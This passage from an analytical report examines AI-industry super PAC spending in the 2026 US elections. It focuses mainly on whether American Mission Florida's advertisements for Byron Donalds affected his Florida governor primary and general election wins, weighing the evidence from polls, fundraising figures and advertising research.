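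It is hard to measure whether the warning worked, because lawmakers rarely announce that they have decided not to sponsor a bill. Neither Jenkins nor WYSU names anyone who backed away from AI regulation because of the race. Florida's Senate passed the AI bill almost unanimously at the end of April, a month after the tracker had counted $2.4 million in spending against Bores. This is only weak evidence that the spending did not deter senators there, since a governor of their own party was also pressing them to vote yes. The threat would matter most to a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill and then run for Congress, as Bores did.

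### Avoiding close races

The AI networks became more cautious after the primaries. In an analysis published on October 29, Sledge compared federal spending records with independent ratings of how competitive each race was and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future and Public First had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

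The 5% is a share of everything the networks had spent, including on primaries. It is small partly because they had spent so little on general elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, says that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and Public First $1.1 million. Leading the Future spent $2.3 million of its $7.4 million, or about 31%, on competitive races, all of it for Darline Graham in South Carolina. The rest went to candidates who were likely to win anyway.

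Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated public anger about data centers and AI. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. But a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, commissioned the poll, and voters often don't know who paid for an advertisement.

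A group might prefer safe seats because it fears a backlash or because it wants access, which likely winners are better able to provide. Jewett and Sullivan saw the desire for access as the motive behind the support for Donalds.

The analysis also appeared five days before the election, so it missed any later spending. Citation Needed puts the network's support for Graham at $5.2 million, more than twice the general election total implied by Sledge's figures. Some of the difference may have been spent earlier in the campaign, but some was probably spent in the final days. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews.

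Sledge's figure is of little use for state races because federal records don't include the advertisements that American Mission Florida bought for Donalds or the $1.5 million that Building the Future reportedly spent in Kansas. The Kansas money alone equaled about 20% of what Leading the Future had spent on all federal general election races by October 26, and it went into a contest decided by fewer than 8,000 votes.

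## The election results and what the money can be shown to have done

Byron Donalds won the Republican primary by almost 23 percentage points and the general election by about 1.3. American Mission Florida's advertisements probably made little difference to either result. They ran mainly in March and early April, when Donalds already had a large lead over other Republicans, and they cost about 1.5% of what his own political committee eventually raised.

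Nobody appears to have published a study of these particular advertisements, so this judgment rests on polls, fundraising records and research on similar campaigns.

### The results

Donalds fell short of a majority in the primary, but Florida has no runoff, so he needed only more votes than anyone else.

| Election | Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican primary, August 18 | Byron Donalds | 810,552 | 47.8% |
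| | Jay Collins | 426,696 | 25.2% |
| | James Fishback | 177,660 | 10.5% |
| | Paul Renner | 144,950 | 8.5% |
| | Seven others | 136,171 | 8.0% |
| General election, November 3 | Byron Donalds (R) | 4,135,955 | 50.0% |
| | David Jolly (D) | 4,030,579 | 48.7% |
| | All others | 105,093 | 1.3% |

The early counts were close to these totals. On primary night, the Washington Examiner's *Byron Donalds set for November faceoff with Democrat David Jolly* (2026) reported Donalds at 48.7% and Collins at 24.8%. The state's canvassing commission was due to certify the primary on August 27, according to the Seminole County Supervisor of Elections' *Seminole County Canvassing Board Certifies Official Results of 2026 Primary Election* (2026).

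In November, the Associated Press called the race at 9:09 p.m. with Donalds ahead 50.1% to 48.7%. His lead was about 108,000 votes the next afternoon, according to unofficial returns in WFTV's *Florida election results by county* (2026), and later counting reduced it to 105,376. Minor candidates and write-ins together received almost exactly as many votes as his lead. Turnout was 60.9%, the second-highest for a Florida midterm in three decades, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida midterm turnout reaches second-highest level in 30 years* (2026).

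The result was much closer than Florida's recent history suggested. DeSantis had won by 19.4 points in 2022, and Republicans had 1.5 million more registered voters than Democrats. In *Florida stays red*, Payne (2026) described the race as far more competitive than anyone expected when Donalds entered it in February 2025.

### How the committee's spending compares with Donalds' own money

Donalds raised money through a campaign account and a political committee, Friends of Byron Donalds. Florida's $3,000 contribution limit applied only to the campaign account. Most candidates for state office now have such a committee. Garcia (2026), in *A billionaire wires to the rescue*, calls the arrangement farcical because the law forbids a $3,001 gift to a candidate but allowed the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin to give $15 million to Donalds' committee.

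The two accounts took in $22.4 million from January through March 2026, including $19.8 million for the committee, the Miami Herald reported. The Byron Donalds Campaign reported that Donalds' total was above $67 million by the end of March (*Trump-Endorsed Byron Donalds Raises Record $22 Million Haul in Q1*, 2026) and had reached $81.1 million by the end of May (*Byron Donalds Surpasses $81 Million Raised from Over 35,000 Donors*, 2026). By late October, Friends of Byron Donalds alone had collected $150.1 million.

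American Mission Florida appears to have spent about $2.25 million on advertisements. The table compares that sum with Donalds' fundraising and his largest known gifts.

| Compared with | Amount | The committee's $2.25 million as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Donalds' fundraising, January–March 2026 | $22.4 million | 10% |
| His total by the end of March | More than $67 million | About 3% |
| His total by the end of May | $81.1 million | 2.8% |
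| Friends of Byron Donalds, late October | $150.1 million | 1.5% |
| Ken Griffin's gifts | $15 million | 15% |
| Jeff Yass' gifts | $7.5 million | 30% |
| GEO Group's gifts | $4.5 million | 50% |

Yass is an investor whose fortune is tied to TikTok's parent company. He was Donalds' largest donor in June, according to *The TikTok billionaire bankrolling Byron Donalds* (Yee, 2026), but Griffin had passed him by October. GEO Group runs private prisons and immigrant detention centers.

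Donalds' totals all exclude spending by outside groups such as American Mission Florida or Public First Action. The percentages therefore compare two sums and don't give the committee's share of all the money spent to elect him. There seems to be no published total for outside spending in the race.

Payne reported that Donalds outraised Jolly by more than $150 million but did not specify which accounts that figure covers. By late October, Jolly's committee had raised roughly $13.3 million, about $137 million less than Donalds' committee. Donalds' regular campaign account had raised another $13.8 million by mid-August, so Payne's figure probably combines both kinds of account.

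The committee's money looked more significant in the spring than it did by the fall. Leading the Future's $3 million transfer in March was larger than the $2.5 million that Yass and the Club for Growth, a conservative group, each gave Donalds that quarter, according to Tampa Free Press' *Byron Donalds Dominates 2026 Fundraising Race As Mom Crashes Florida Campaign Stop* (2026). WLRN's *Byron Donalds continues fundraising domination in Florida governor's race* (2026) reported that Donalds still had $65.8 million on June 1, which implies he had spent only about $15 million since entering the race. American Mission Florida's advertisements added roughly 15% to that spending.

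But the same bank balance is a good reason to doubt that he needed the help. Donalds could have bought all of the committee's advertising with less than 4% of his cash. If Leading the Future had stayed out of Florida, he could have run the same message about Trump's endorsement whenever he thought it necessary.

### The polls before and after the March advertisements

Donalds was leading before anyone had paid for a television ad supporting him. In a poll of Republican primary voters in early December 2025, he led Collins 38% to 9%, according to Orlando Weekly. By then, a committee supporting Collins had been advertising for weeks. Trump endorsed Donalds at the start of the campaign, a year before American Mission Florida existed.

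Polls in February 2026 put Donalds 18 to 39 points ahead of his nearest rival. Polls that began in late March or at the start of April, after the committee's advertisements had been running for a few weeks, put him 24 to 42 points ahead. In one of these, an Emerson College poll of March 29–31, Donalds had 46%, none of his rivals had more than 4%, and 39% of Republicans were undecided (Costeines, 2026, *Byron Donalds Holds 5-Point Edge Over David Jolly in Governor's Race (POLL)*).

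Those ranges combine polls from firms with different methods, so comparing one firm's polls over time is more useful. The Republican firm Fabrizio, Lee & Associates had Donalds at 45% in early January, 54% in late April and 53% in mid-July. The nine-point rise by April is larger than sampling error alone would normally produce. Over roughly the same months, the share of Republican primary voters who knew about Trump's endorsement also rose by nine points.

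One would expect that pattern if advertisements about the endorsement were working, but also if Republicans were learning about it some other way. Donalds' campaign promoted it constantly, even putting "Trump-Endorsed" in the headline of its fundraising announcement, and Florida's Republican establishment was moving to support him. The polls can't separate the effect of the advertisements from these other causes.

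Even if the advertisements produced the whole nine-point gain and it lasted until August, moving all nine points from Donalds to Collins would still leave Donalds ahead, by about 39% to 34%. To change the winner, the advertisements would have had to win over about 192,000 people who would otherwise have voted for Collins, which is 11% of everyone who voted in the primary and nearly a quarter of Donalds' supporters.

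Donalds' share of the vote in August was also less than two points higher than in the Emerson poll, while Collins rose from 4% to 25% over the same period. Individual voters may have moved in both directions, but on balance the Republicans who were undecided in March went to Donalds' opponents. Collins' financial support included $5 million from Propel Florida LLC, which WLRN described as a group formed to combat big technology companies. That gift was more than twice what American Mission Florida appears to have spent on advertisements for Donalds.

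### What research on television advertising suggests

A field experiment in Texas closely resembled the Florida campaign in timing and cost. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues ran it with Governor Rick Perry's campaign in the opening months of the 2006 election and reported it in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). The campaign spent about $2 million on television and radio. The researchers randomly assigned the start date and volume of television advertising in each media market, and a polling firm interviewed about 1,000 registered voters a day.

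Campaigns normally advertise where they expect it to help, so without random assignment it is hard to tell whether the advertisements changed opinion or followed it. In Texas, the heaviest week of television advertising, enough for an average viewer to see about ten spots, raised Perry's support by roughly five points. Most of that gain disappeared within a week or two.

If Florida's voters responded the same way, the committee's advertisements could have given Donalds a few extra points in the Panhandle and Tampa Bay while they aired. Little of that gain would have remained by the primary, more than four months later. The initial gain may also have been smaller, since $2.25 million buys less airtime now than $2 million did in 2006, and some of the money may not have gone to airtime.

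The Texas result may understate the effect in Florida. Perry was a sitting governor whom most voters already knew, while many Florida Republicans had no firm view of Donalds. Primary voters also can't choose by party, so other information is more useful to them. And voters might remember that Trump endorsed Donalds even after forgetting the advertisement, which is less likely with a vague good impression of a candidate.

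In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that advertising had much larger effects in races below the presidential level, including those for governor. They studied elections from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties that saw different advertisements because they were in different media markets. Advertising worked mainly by persuading people, not by getting a party's own supporters to vote. But the study covers general elections, in which party loyalty limits how many voters are open to persuasion, and it does not show that the effects of a few weeks of spring advertising can last until a summer primary.

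Public First Action's advertisements began about a month before the vote, which suggests they had a better chance of affecting the primary. But Donalds already had a large lead by then, so even a stronger effect would probably not have changed the winner.

A more direct test would compare places where American Mission Florida's advertisements ran with places where they did not. The published polls can't be used for this because they covered the whole state. County election results might work, but a simple comparison would be misleading because the committee seems to have concentrated on areas outside Donalds' home region. With no advertisements anywhere, he would probably have done worse in those areas than at home, so advertisements that worked could appear to have had no effect.

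### The narrow win in November

Reversing the general election would have taken a much smaller shift in votes than reversing the primary. If about 52,700 of Donalds' voters, or 0.64% of the votes cast, had chosen Jolly instead, Jolly would have won. But the close result is not enough to conclude that more than $2 million of advertising moved at least that many votes.

The same argument could be made for almost anything else that happened in the campaign. Griffin gave Donalds' committee $5 million in October, Trump campaigned with Donalds late that month, and Republicans had a large advantage in registered voters. Any of these could have moved 0.64% of the vote. A close result means that a small effect would have been enough to decide the election, but it doesn't show that a particular advertisement had any effect.

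American Mission Florida's known advertising is especially unlikely to explain the result, because it ended about seven months before the election and was aimed at Republican primary voters. In an exit poll, 92% of Republicans said they voted for Donalds, and most of them would presumably have supported their party's nominee without seeing an advertisement in March. Any advertising the group bought in the fall would be more relevant, but no published report describes any.

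The spring advertisements' message linking Donalds to Trump may even have become a disadvantage with voters who still remembered it in November. In the same exit poll, 55% of voters disapproved of Trump, and Jolly won 85% of that group. Jolly sometimes called Donalds "Donald Trump's guy." Donalds had started to play down the association, and Cameron and Commander reported that he had removed pictures of Trump from his campaign website by September.

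There is little sign that the advertisements helped Donalds indirectly by discouraging other Republicans from running. Collins, Renner and Fishback all stayed on the ballot, and the $67 million Donalds had raised by the end of March gave potential rivals far more reason to stay out.

### Whether AI support cost Donalds votes

Data centers were one of the issues that made the general election difficult for Donalds. Cameron and Commander list them with property insurance, taxes and Trump's policies in a broader argument about the cost of living. Donalds' opponents in both elections also criticized his support from the AI industry, so the money may have lost him some votes as well as won him some.

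No published Florida poll seems to have included a question about whether the AI industry's support affected voters' opinion of Donalds. The closest evidence is the Guardrails Alliance's poll in three other states, which suggested that help from an AI super PAC would put many voters off. But that poll was about a hypothetical candidate, and voters who dislike AI money may still vote for someone who agrees with them on taxes or immigration.

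Polls of the Florida primary are also inconclusive. Change Research, a Democratic firm, found that Donalds' support fell from 48% in May to 37% in July, after Renner and Fishback had begun attacking him over data centers. Fabrizio, Lee & Associates found almost no change between late April and mid-July. Even if the drop was real, the growth of Collins' campaign could explain it as easily as the data center issue could.

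Donalds' final margin was also three points smaller than his lead in polling averages at the end of October, which was about four points. Polling error, late decisions by voters and opposition to Trump could each help explain the gap, and none of these figures isolates the effect of AI.

The support could have hurt Donalds by tying him to the AI industry, but any damage is hard to measure. The advertisements gave viewers no reason to connect him with the industry, but journalists and his opponents repeatedly did. His opponents could have made much the same criticism without American Mission Florida, because his own campaign also had AI donors.

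The advertisements' persuasive effect had probably faded by summer, while criticism of Donalds' AI donors continued into the fall. Leading the Future's support could therefore have lost him more votes in November than it gained him, though not enough to lose him the election.
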